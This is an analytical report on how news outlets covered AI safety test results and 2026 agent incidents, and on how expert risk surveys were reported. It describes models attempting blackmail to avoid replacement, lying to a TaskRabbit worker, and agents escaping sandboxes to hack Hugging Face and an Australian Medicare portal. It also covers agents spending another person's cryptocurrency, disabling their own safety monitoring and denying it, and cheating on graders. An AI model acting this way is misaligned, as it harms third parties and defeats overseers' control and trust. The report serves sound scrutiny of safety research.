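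OpenAI included a short account of the TaskRabbit test in GPT-4's system card. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), that account omitted the prompts and the human help. Reporters had little other information. Boing Boing (2023) reprinted the steps and remarked that, with cash and TaskRabbit, "apparently anything is possible". Vice wrote that GPT-4 had deceived a real person "in order to get what it wanted done", but warned that some details were unclear.

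The story grew as people retold it. In late 2024 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told viewers of the American talk show *Morning Joe* that GPT-4, unable to pass a CAPTCHA test, had found a website for hiring humans and asked one to do it. In his version, hiring a person was the model's own idea. One of the hosts called the account "terrifying".

The Alignment Research Center released a fuller record because the excerpt had "received more attention than we anticipated". It explained that researchers had helped the model past seemingly trivial obstacles to explore abilities just beyond the reach of current systems. That is a sensible way to look ahead, but it means the run didn't show what GPT-4 could do alone. OpenAI was the first to leave out this set-up.

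People who corrected the story made mistakes too. Summerfield and colleagues wrote that the transcript was not public, although the center's document contains most of it, with some prompts redacted. Quanta Magazine corrected its description of how humans guided the model, but the article still attributes the instructions to OpenAI's researchers at one point. The article also plays down the lie on the grounds that poor eyesight is a statistically likely reason for failing a CAPTCHA. That may well explain the model's wording, but the model still gave a false answer to a direct question from someone who did not know about the experiment.

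### Claude Opus 4 and blackmail

The blackmail test of May 2025 is the best case for comparing headlines with their source, because Anthropic described the set-up in detail from the start. The testers gave Claude Opus 4 invented emails about an affair and the model's coming replacement, and told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs, the well-known figure, when the emails implied that the replacement was more capable and shared its values. It did so more often when they implied that the replacement did not share its values.

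Anthropic also reported that the model strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, such as "emailing pleas to key decisionmakers", but the testers had designed the scenario so that pleading could not help.

Headlines about the Claude Opus 4 blackmail test left out different details. The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* states the result as a general rule with one condition, but the testers had also given the model a secret to exploit and blocked every other way to avoid removal. Ynetnews' *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators* implies that the target was Anthropic's own staff, although the engineer in the test worked for a fictional company. The headline of Nolan (2025), *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*, presents the fictional affair as real.

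All three articles explain in the text that the scenario was a test. The BBC's also reports that the model had to choose between blackmail and being replaced, that it otherwise preferred to plead, and that Anthropic called the behaviour "rare and difficult to elicit". A reader who finished the BBC article would have understood the experiment well, so only its headline was at fault.

The news agency AFP did the reverse in Urbain (2025), *AI is learning to lie, scheme, and threaten its creators*, which had "during stress-testing scenarios" in the headline but opened with Claude having "lashed back by blackmailing an engineer". Further down, the article says that such behaviour appears only when researchers deliberately put models in extreme scenarios. It never mentions that the engineer and the affair were invented, which makes this a case of omitted set-up. "Lashed back" also suggests a temper,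 which the test gives no evidence of.

The test showed that Claude Opus 4 could work out how to use a secret as a threat, and that in this scenario it usually did so without being told to blackmail anyone. To estimate how often this would happen in real use, one would multiply how often a model ends up in such a situation by how often it then resorts to blackmail. Nobody measured how often real users create such a situation. If one office in a million met the same conditions, an invented figure, a blackmail rate of 84% would mean less than one case per million offices.

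Anthropic judged that the extreme behaviour did not reflect "a tendency that is present in ordinary contexts", and that its various concerns about the model did not add up to a major new risk. It had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion about its own product, but it had also published the evidence that made people doubt it.

Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, gives the rates for five of the 16 models that Anthropic tested in June 2025:

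| Model | Developer | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

Claude Opus 4 had scored 84% a month earlier, so the figure probably depends a good deal on the details of the scenario. The researchers wrote that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" and that real deployments usually offer better alternatives. In another scenario, which they called "extremely contrived", a model could let a company executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Most of the models did so when they faced both replacement and a conflict with the executive's goals.

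Fox 5 DC's headline *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds* replaced this fictional executive with humans in general. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) is a legal scholar's serious discussion of the study, but its title also replaces the executive, in this case with the reader.

### Are contrived tests worth reporting?

Some critics think the researchers got the result they set out to get. David Sacks, co-chair of the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, called the study "irresponsible" on television in 2026. Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* reports him saying that the researchers had revised the prompt over 200 times to get a "headline-grabbing result", that their set-up made blackmail "really the only logical result", and that a year later nobody had seen such behaviour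 "in the wild".

Sacks was responding to Betsy Atkins, who chairs a Google Cloud advisory board and had said that every one of the models "burrowed into systems" it had no permission to enter. That overstates the blackmail test, in which the testers gave the model access to the emails. Sacks also overstated his case. A model could always accept its replacement, and even in May's test, Claude Opus 4 did not resort to blackmail in 16% of the runs behind the 84% figure.

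Summerfield and colleagues make a more careful argument, comparing this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. Trainers reported astonishing feats until one of them, Herb Terrace, recorded sessions with his chimpanzee Nim and discovered that the humans had been prompting the signs without realising it. An elaborate story that leaves a model no harmless option may cue it in much the same way. Summerfield and colleagues also complain that many of the studies rely on striking anecdotes and that, as far as they could tell, none of the main ones they reviewed had passed formal peer review.

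Critics want experiments to include control conditions, which are comparison runs that could reveal a more ordinary explanation. For example, a model told both to finish a task and to shut down may waver between the two, and researchers then report that it resists being shut down. A model told to recommend one dessert, but given information that another is better, might waver just as much, and nobody would consider that dangerous. Without such a comparison, it is hard to know whether the first model has a drive for survival or is confused by conflicting instructions.

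Summerfield and colleagues' last complaint is about language that treats models as though each had a settled character with aims of its own. Anthropic's researchers, for example, wrote that the models "calculated it as the optimal path". Summerfield and colleagues prefer to compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being one. They ask for better evidence because they think the risk deserves to be taken seriously.

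*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a post on an internet forum, defends the tests as a way to find out whether a behaviour can occur and under what conditions. (It also claims that every model exceeded 80%, but DeepSeek-R1's figure was 79%.) Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, told Urbain that "what we're observing is a real phenomenon". Similar results across companies support Hobbhahn, since one developer's mistake is unlikely to have caused them all. But they are weaker evidence than independent discoveries would be, because companies train their models on much of the same text.

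A model might also be playing along with an obvious fiction. Fox 5 DC reported one finding that counts against this explanation, which is that blackmail was more common when the models "believed" the situation was real than when they took it for a test. But researchers infer such beliefs from what a model writes, which may not reflect how it reached its decision. Whether a model is role-playing may not matter much for safety. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that there is a lot of "magical thinking" about AI, but that systems with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic harm "even if they're just role-playing".

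Mitchell disagrees with Geoffrey Hinton about AI systems' motives. In a lecture in July 2025, Hinton described a chatbot that had learned it would be replaced and copied itself to another server, and concluded that such systems "want to survive like we do". Quanta Magazine matched this to an Apollo Research experiment in which the testers had ordered the model to achieve a goal "at all cost". Hinton had left out that instruction, and told the magazine that he had relied on a paragraph in Anthropic's system card. He defended his conclusion by citing instrumental convergence, the idea that an agent has to survive to achieve whatever goal people give it. Mitchell replied that people do not work this way, since someone who goes to fetch a cup of coffee doesn't start by trying to accumulate all the world's resources. Hinton's argument, if right, explains survival only as a means to an end. The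 words "like we do" imply that the systems also want to live for its own sake, which neither the argument nor the experiment shows.

The best practical argument for contrived tests is that the blackmail test led to a fix. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) traced most of the problem to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat, with no practice in using tools. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. A perfect score can also mislead people. Practice on artificial scenarios brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations unlike its training it still misbehaved much more often than later models did. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks cannot yet rule out a model taking catastrophic action on its own.

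The researchers have since become more explicit about what their results mean. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report that models in simulated workplaces secretly altered code and helped users commit fraud. They write that "these are not real-world incidents" and describe them as early warning signs. They also advise caution about their percentages, because they were looking for failures and often tailored scenarios to particular models. A low rate for one company's model may only mean that they did not find a situation that triggers the behaviour. As a similar case outside testing, they cite an AI agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer to pressure him into accepting its code.

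Publicity gives the labs reasons both to disclose such results and to withhold them. Quanta Magazine suggested that frightening stories are "the best advertising money can't buy", while Fortune (2025) asked whether the backlash against Anthropic would discourage other companies from being as open. The advertising theory fits the CAPTCHA story better than the blackmail one. Leaving out the human help made GPT-4 look more capable than it was, whereas Anthropic published the details that made its result less alarming.

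### Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened on January 28, 2026, was a public demonstration. Its creator, Matt Schlicht, wanted a discussion site like Reddit where only AI agents could post, and he built it with the help of his own agent. Within days, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, the site had a claimed 1.5 million agents and more than 124,000 posts. One person's agent founded a religion called "crustafarianism", with its own website. Another agent complained that "the humans are screenshotting us", and others responded by proposing an agents-only language.

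Some headlines warned of an AI uprising. The headline of Live Science's *What is Moltbook?* described the site as threatening a "total purge" of humanity, but added that some experts suspected a hoax. Davidson (2026) contradicted the headline *AI bots are plotting 'total human extinction'* a few lines into the article, writing that "the reality is far less apocalyptic than it sounds".

Fortune (2026) reported that the security firm Wiz had soon traced Moltbook's 1.5 million agents to roughly 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. The site could not tell an agent from "a human with a script". Four days later, Fortune (2026) described how Gal Nagli of Wiz had been able to pose as any agent and edit any post. Nagli then helped Moltbook fix the flaws.

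Some of the most widely shared posts were fakes. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, shared one that called for private spaces where humans could not watch. *MIT Technology Review* found that a person pretending to be a bot had written it, according to Business Today (2026). *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several viral screenshots either came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. The institute is one of the organisations best known for warning about extinction from AI, so Stewart had no obvious interest in playing down the danger.

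People did not necessarily write everything on Moltbook. *MIT Technology Review*, quoted in Schneier's *On Moltbook* (2026), called even the genuine bots' posts "more puppetry than autonomy", because humans create the accounts and write the instructions. But an instruction to take part in a forum does not determine what an agent will post there. An analysis of the site's first three days, cited in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found the line between human and AI authorship "fundamentally ambiguous". Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* proposes asking whether a post had real causes and effects, as a more tractable test than whether the agents "really" meant what they wrote. For instance, if an agent complains about working on a cryptocurrency site, one can check whether its owner gave it that job.

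The talk of private languages reminded one former Facebook researcher of the 2017 chatbot panic. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) cites a "total purge" headline from "one normally sober science website" as an example of breathless coverage. The words match the first half of Live Science's headline but omit the second half, which said that experts suspected a hoax. Unless Live Science added that half later, the article made the headline seem more alarmist than it was.

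According to Fortune (2026), the Moltbook conversations about wiping out humanity were largely fake, but researchers found widespread malware and exposed databases of passwords and email addresses. These security problems were the real danger, and they put the people who had signed up their agents at risk.

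## How real incidents with AI agents were reported in 2026

In several of the most alarming AI stories of 2026, AI agents broke into computers belonging to organisations that had no part in any experiment. These incidents were real, so nobody could dismiss them as a colonel's misstatement or a test with an invented victim. Judging whether reporters exaggerated requires comparing their stories with what the companies disclosed, which was sometimes more alarming.

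### OpenAI's incident reports

The most serious case was the hacking of Hugging Face in July. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. The models escaped the closed environment that was meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes what followed largely to cheating. Agents stuck on hard tasks searched for answers on other companies' computers and shared what they found on an improvised message board. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Breaking into Hugging Face did not improve the agents' scores. Most already had the right answer, also by cheating, but mistakenly believed that the grading program would reject it.

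OpenAI's own description of the incident was about as alarming as any a reporter might have written. The company called it a "warning shot" for the world and wrote that agents could now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". It also reported that some agents had refused to join in, and that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. That figure comes from an evaluation OpenAI built around the same hacking test, so it doesn't guarantee how ChatGPT will behave, but it suggests that the agents' behaviour in July is a poor guide to what most users will encounter.

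On September 16 OpenAI published six more cases, in which unreleased models hid errors, misused credentials or moved files online during training and testing, according to *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* (Kanchwala). Headlines about the announcement differed widely in tone. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) was among the plainest, while CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* put the assessment in quotation marks. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) used stronger language but still mentioned that the company had come forward. The Daily Beast's *AI Goes Rogue in Terrifying New Incident* was the most alarming, and it referred to only one incident without saying what had happened.

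By October 16, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases, most from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) described the newest ones in enough detail for readers to judge them. In one, which OpenAI rated "critical", a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked its request. In another, a model found somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet and made a payment from it to finish a task. According to OpenAI, the model "questioned whether it had permission", then reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

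Forlini's headline uses the word "rogue", but the article gives a more ordinary explanation. Yoshua Bengio had argued in September that when an automatic grader misses cheating, it also rewards it, which makes the model more likely to cheat again. The hospital case fits this account because the grader did not consistently flag the model's behavior and marked some of its responses correct.

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers OpenAI's report of October 20. The company said that agents on routine coding jobs had taken their instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and that one had then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no "satisfying explanation". Much of the coverage reported this uncertainty. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026),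 an AFP report, said that OpenAI had not determined whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or inclined to evade monitoring. Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, also said that the reason was still unknown. This coverage was more careful than coverage of the blackmail test, which often left out the word "rare".

### The Medicare breach

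Early on June 19, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the episode from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. The company's review "found no evidence" that the agent had reached patients' records, personal information or passwords.

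The SBS News headline *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) suggests a larger breach than the hacking of a statistics portal. To most Australians, Medicare means their own claims and medical history, and the portal holds neither. The summary under the headline corrected the impression by quoting the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, who said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage". Coker's (2026) headline, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, was accurate because it included the word "Portal", and the article's first sentence specified that it was the statistics portal.

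In November, Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reported that Albanese had called the breach's direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Much of his anger was about the delay. Kobie (2026) put that complaint in the headline, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. This probably gave readers a better idea of the dispute than a headline about hacking would have.

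The Australian incident was an important story even though its effects were small. The agent had a research task that any student could do legally, and it broke into a government computer anyway. That is more surprising than the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents were taking a hacking test. An article that mentioned only that no records were stolen would have reassured readers too much.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the outside checks

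On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not offer to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that AI models could now beat everyone except the most skilled people at finding weaknesses in software and making use of them. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it to a group of technology companies and more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

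Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had said the model was "too dangerous to release". Those words do not appear in Anthropic's announcement. The company said there that it did not plan to make this model generally available, but that its "eventual goal" was to let people use models of this class safely. The paraphrase was a fair description of the situation in April, though it made a temporary decision sound permanent.

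Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos came with what the security expert Schneier (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, called "a barrage of hair-raising anecdotes", and the news soon reached people who do not follow software security. In the *New York Times*, Thomas Friedman put aside the war with Iran to write about a "stunning advance" in AI. Newport criticised that column in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* Marcus wrote in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that "we were played" to a certain degree. He thought the model was only incrementally better than recent ones, and said open models could already do a fair amount of what it did. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whose own video on the subject had struck some people as alarmist, was less sure and put himself at "50/50" in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

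This was one of the few alarming claims about AI that outsiders could test. The British government's AI Security Institute had the model attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The institute estimated that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. But the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

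*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published in June 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, separates two skills that most headlines combined. An attacker needs both to find a flaw, which means noticing a weakness in a program, and to exploit it, which means working out how to use that weakness, for example to run their own code on somebody else's machine.

To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview's score with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had seen little difference between the two models, but Epoch AI found that some of the scores they had used were for an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's check was not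 wholly independent, since some of its scores came from the developers' own documents, but the British institute's separate tests support the same conclusion.

The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record rose to 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This rise does not prove that Mythos Preview was a leap forward, because Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of the model, and many more people searching will find more flaws even with an old tool. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was more advanced at finding problems than earlier tools.

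Epoch AI concluded that the model was a major advance in exploiting flaws but that its advantage in finding them was unclear. It also said the model's abilities were not "just 'hype'". Anthropic had claimed a leap in both skills, so the public evidence clearly supported half of its claim. Marcus also looks half right. Epoch AI cites a company that says small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, but "incrementally better" does not fit the exploitation results. Readers waited two months for this assessment, and by then far fewer were likely to be paying attention.

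### "Rogue", "escape" and "disobey"

Some headlines on Mythos Preview were about its escape from a test sandbox rather than its skill at hacking. Landymore reported in *Anthropic Warns That “Reckless” Claude Mythos Escaped a Sandbox Environment During Testing* that a researcher learned of the model's success from an unexpected email while eating a sandwich in a park. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, the testers had instructed the model to get past the restrictions and contact the researcher. An article on the Chinese portal NetEase left this out and said that "no one told it to do this". That is wrong about the escape and the email, though the model did post details of its method on public websites without being told to.

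The word "escape" is literally correct here, as it is for the Hugging Face agents, but it also suggests a prisoner who wants to be free, which neither disclosure supports. "Disobey" fits the sandbox test worst, because the model was following instructions when it got out. "Reckless" came from Anthropic, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company used the term loosely and did not generally mean it to imply anything about the model's internal reasoning.

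Several prominent researchers deliberately use the language of intention. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that recent models show a greater tendency to "cheat, lie, and scheme to achieve a goal". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute, quoted in Common Dreams, said that the Hugging Face attack happened "because the model wanted to do well on an exam". He chose this language to make the attack sound less malicious, but still insisted that "the AI itself was the attacker". In Shepparton News, Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies what AI agents can do and what motivates them, compared the agents to a boy who cheats in every class, not just computer class. The comparison is useful because it implies that, if the cause is a general habit of cheating, the agents will also cheat on tasks unrelated to hacking, as OpenAI's agents did.

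Summerfield and colleagues, however, object to describing models as if they had settled characters and aims, and The Observation Deck described the Hugging Face attack as only a human failure to contain a program. Both objections are reasonable, but a failure of containment explains only how the agents got out, and it is hard to explain why they then attacked another company without mentioning a goal.

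OpenAI's published extracts from the agents' written reasoning support parts of each view. One agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and added "Yet goal solution." Others read the message board, called the activity unethical and declined to take part. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a second agent posted "GO", which the first agent took as authorisation. Waiting for another program's permission fits poorly with the idea of a rebellion. Wildeford's exam analogy doesn't account for the agents that stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might help the group. As with the blackmail test, though, written reasoning is uncertain evidence of why a model acted.

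"Rogue" is therefore defensible if it means that agents did things nobody had authorised, but misleading if readers take it to mean that they revolted. An agent disobeys only if it registers an instruction or prohibition and overrides it. The model that got around the block on the hospital data comes close, since it repeatedly questioned whether its actions were ethical. The October monitoring case may be more like misplaced obedience, though OpenAI has not ruled out something worse. TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails* also said in its headline that the agents "then lied about it". OpenAI had written that one agent "falsely claimed" something. A lie is deliberate, and the company did not yet know whether the false claim was.

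Some of this vocabulary came from OpenAI itself, which wrote that agents "set their sights on" its internal networks and that some "walked away" from the group. A newspaper that prefers neutral language has to be more careful than the company it is reporting on. Instead of "went rogue", it could write "did something nobody had authorised", which is longer but keeps everything that the disclosures establish.

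### Late and incomplete disclosure

Journalists cannot report an incident that a company has not found or has kept to itself. OpenAI's cases of 2026 became public after very different delays:

| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki | From mid-May | Weeks before it became public | Early September |
| Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 23 |
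| Cryptocurrency wallet | June 26 | September | Mid-October |
| Hugging Face | From July 10 | July 20 | July 21 |
| Weakened monitoring | October 3 and 6 | October | October 20 |

Because of the delays, incidents became public out of order. According to ABC News, when OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, it called the attack the first known autonomous AI cyberattack. But an OpenAI agent had broken into the Medicare portal three weeks before that attack. July stories that repeated the claim were accurate about what anyone knew at the time, but they made such incidents seem rarer than they were.

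Some of the delay arose because OpenAI didn't notice the Medicare breach until it went back over "billions" of training and test runs. It then took at least 29 days to write to Services Australia, and used an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The Australian side was also slow. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

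OpenAI learned that its agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki that they used to exchange messages. It chose to say nothing until outside researchers published the evidence. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's explanation that the case was "similar to the ones we'd shared". After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Fortune (2026) describes a post in which one of them said the company had refused to answer. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI also pointed out that the industry has no standard for reporting misbehaviour that is not a conventional security breach. The lack of a standard is a fair reason to be unsure what to publish, but a weaker reason for not answering a direct question from lawmakers.

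Coverage can be milder than a disclosure, even one that is already available. In late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gave this the prominence it deserved, and quoted the technical report's statement that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI wrote in its blog post of the same day that they "should have", an admission of fault missing from the Axios quotation.

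Forlini's August article on the attack, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), went further, and its headline promised to tell readers what OpenAI "still hasn't disclosed". *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), an earlier paper, had tried to prevent such gaps by recommending what an incident report should include and what information companies should keep for investigators who ask for it.

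Uneven disclosure also makes it hard to compare companies. METR, an organisation that tests AI models,
published a collection called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which draws 24 of its incidents from public documents. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. This doesn't show that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often, because a company that publishes nothing would not appear in the list. Similarly, the long run of stories about OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 partly reflects OpenAI's new habit of publishing. Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had hacked real systems during testing. The AI Security Institute identified 19 events in one of its own hacking evaluations, unrelated to the 19 cases on OpenAI's page. OpenAI reported that only two of these events involved an OpenAI model and that the other 17 involved models from another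 lab, which it did not name.

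## What surveys of AI experts find

Most critics who accuse journalists of exaggerating the danger of AI compare the coverage with expert opinion. The best-known expert figure, a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity, comes from a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. That edition is still the latest with published results, although Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote in *FAQ* (Grace, 2025) that the results of a 2024 edition were "coming soon".

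### The survey behind the 5% figure

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed researchers who had published in any of six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. The team wrote to everyone it could reach, using 18,459 working email addresses, and offered $50 for taking part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views on extinction would have no special reason to accept or decline. The team received 2,778 responses (15%).

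Nearly all respondents answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume such machines would exist one day, then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each person also received one of three further questions about extinction, chosen at random.

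| What the researchers estimated | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same outcome, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same outcome from AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

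The median is the middle answer when all the answers stand in order of size. (The paper at one point describes the 51% as giving a chance "greater than 10%", but if 51% of answers had been above 10%, the median could not have been 10%.)

Researchers asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave a higher median than those asked about extinction from AI by any route. Losing control is only one of those routes, so extinction that way can't be more likely. Different people answered each version, so no individual was inconsistent, but the group's answers were. This is a wording effect, a difference in answers caused by how a question is phrased. Perhaps naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. Whatever the reason, a gap as small as that between 5% and 10% is weak evidence of what researchers believe.

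Wording had a large effect on other answers too. Researchers asked to name the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of being possible put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities for fixed years put the 50% point 34 years away. In an earlier experiment cited by Grace and colleagues, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning. Grace doubts that AI researchers who answered 5% meant something so small, since anyone thinking of one in a million would more naturally have typed 0% or 1%.

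Of the researchers who took part, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, although almost half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Asked about eleven worrying scenarios, 86% of respondents said that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh. This fits O'Donovan and colleagues' finding that few researchers name existential risk as their greatest worry.

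Grace and colleagues also asked 671 of the researchers how far people's concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research. Of these, 44% answered "to a large extent" and another 11% "almost entirely", so a majority thought the concerns rested largely on misunderstanding. A researcher could consistently hold this view and still give the 5% figure, for instance by thinking that people fear robots that resent humans when they should fear AI systems with badly specified goals.

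Researchers' opinions and news coverage moved in different directions after the launch of ChatGPT. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the average estimate fell from 14% to 9%. The median stayed at 5%. Ryazanov and colleagues found that the share of news articles mentioning danger grew over roughly the same period. Much of that growth concerned fraud and cheating, so it doesn't prove that the press exaggerated, but the more worried tone of the news did not reflect growing worry among researchers.

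### One set of answers, four headlines

Suppose that ten experts estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe and answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70%. These numbers are invented. A journalist could truthfully write any of four headlines about them:

| Calculation | Headline |
|---|---|
| The median is 5% | Typical expert sees 5% risk of AI catastrophe |
| The mean is 16.3% | Experts put risk of AI catastrophe at 16% on average |
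| Six of the ten said 5% or more | Most experts see at least a 5% risk of AI catastrophe |
| Six of the ten said 5% or less | Most experts put risk of AI catastrophe at 5% or lower |

The mean is the sum of the answers, 163, divided by ten. It is more than three times the median because two people supplied 120 of the 163 points. If the most worried expert had answered 90% instead of 70%, the mean would rise to 18.3% and the median would stay the same. The last two headlines are both true because two other people answered exactly 5% and are counted in both majorities.

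Readers need to know which average a story is using, because the median and the mean suit different purposes. The median describes a typical expert and keeps a few extreme answers from dominating. The mean makes sense for someone who has to act without knowing which expert to trust, because if each of the ten is equally likely to be right, the overall chance of catastrophe is the mean, 16.3%.

The real survey has a similar gap between mean and median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives both figures for the broadest extinction question, a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites only a mean, "a mean 14.4% extinction risk within 100 years", which is nearly three times the median for that question. The question also covered disempowerment, which this description omits.

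News headlines mostly used the lower number. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines of January 2024 were variations on the claim that researchers think there is a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity. This presented the median answer as a shared belief, although the answers in the paper ranged from zero to near certainty. It also narrowed the outcome to being wiped out. Grace accepts that this simplification can mislead, and suspects that respondents gave only a small part of their probability to literal extinction, since several wrote in other kinds of disaster. The headlines were nevertheless restrained in their choice of number, because journalists could have accurately reported the higher mean, or that about half of the researchers saw at least a 10% chance.

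Scientific American's own headline has a similar fault, stating as fact that the survey exaggerates when the line beneath it says only that the survey "may have been biased". The article reports serious objections from researchers, but none of those researchers had measured an exaggeration.

### Objections to the survey

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained that the survey invited "baseless speculation" about extinction without specifying how it would happen. The criticism is fair for most of the questions. One version did name a broad cause, human inability to control advanced AI, and it drew the highest estimates, so vagueness alone does not explain the high numbers. But even that version did not describe a mechanism that anyone could check step by step.

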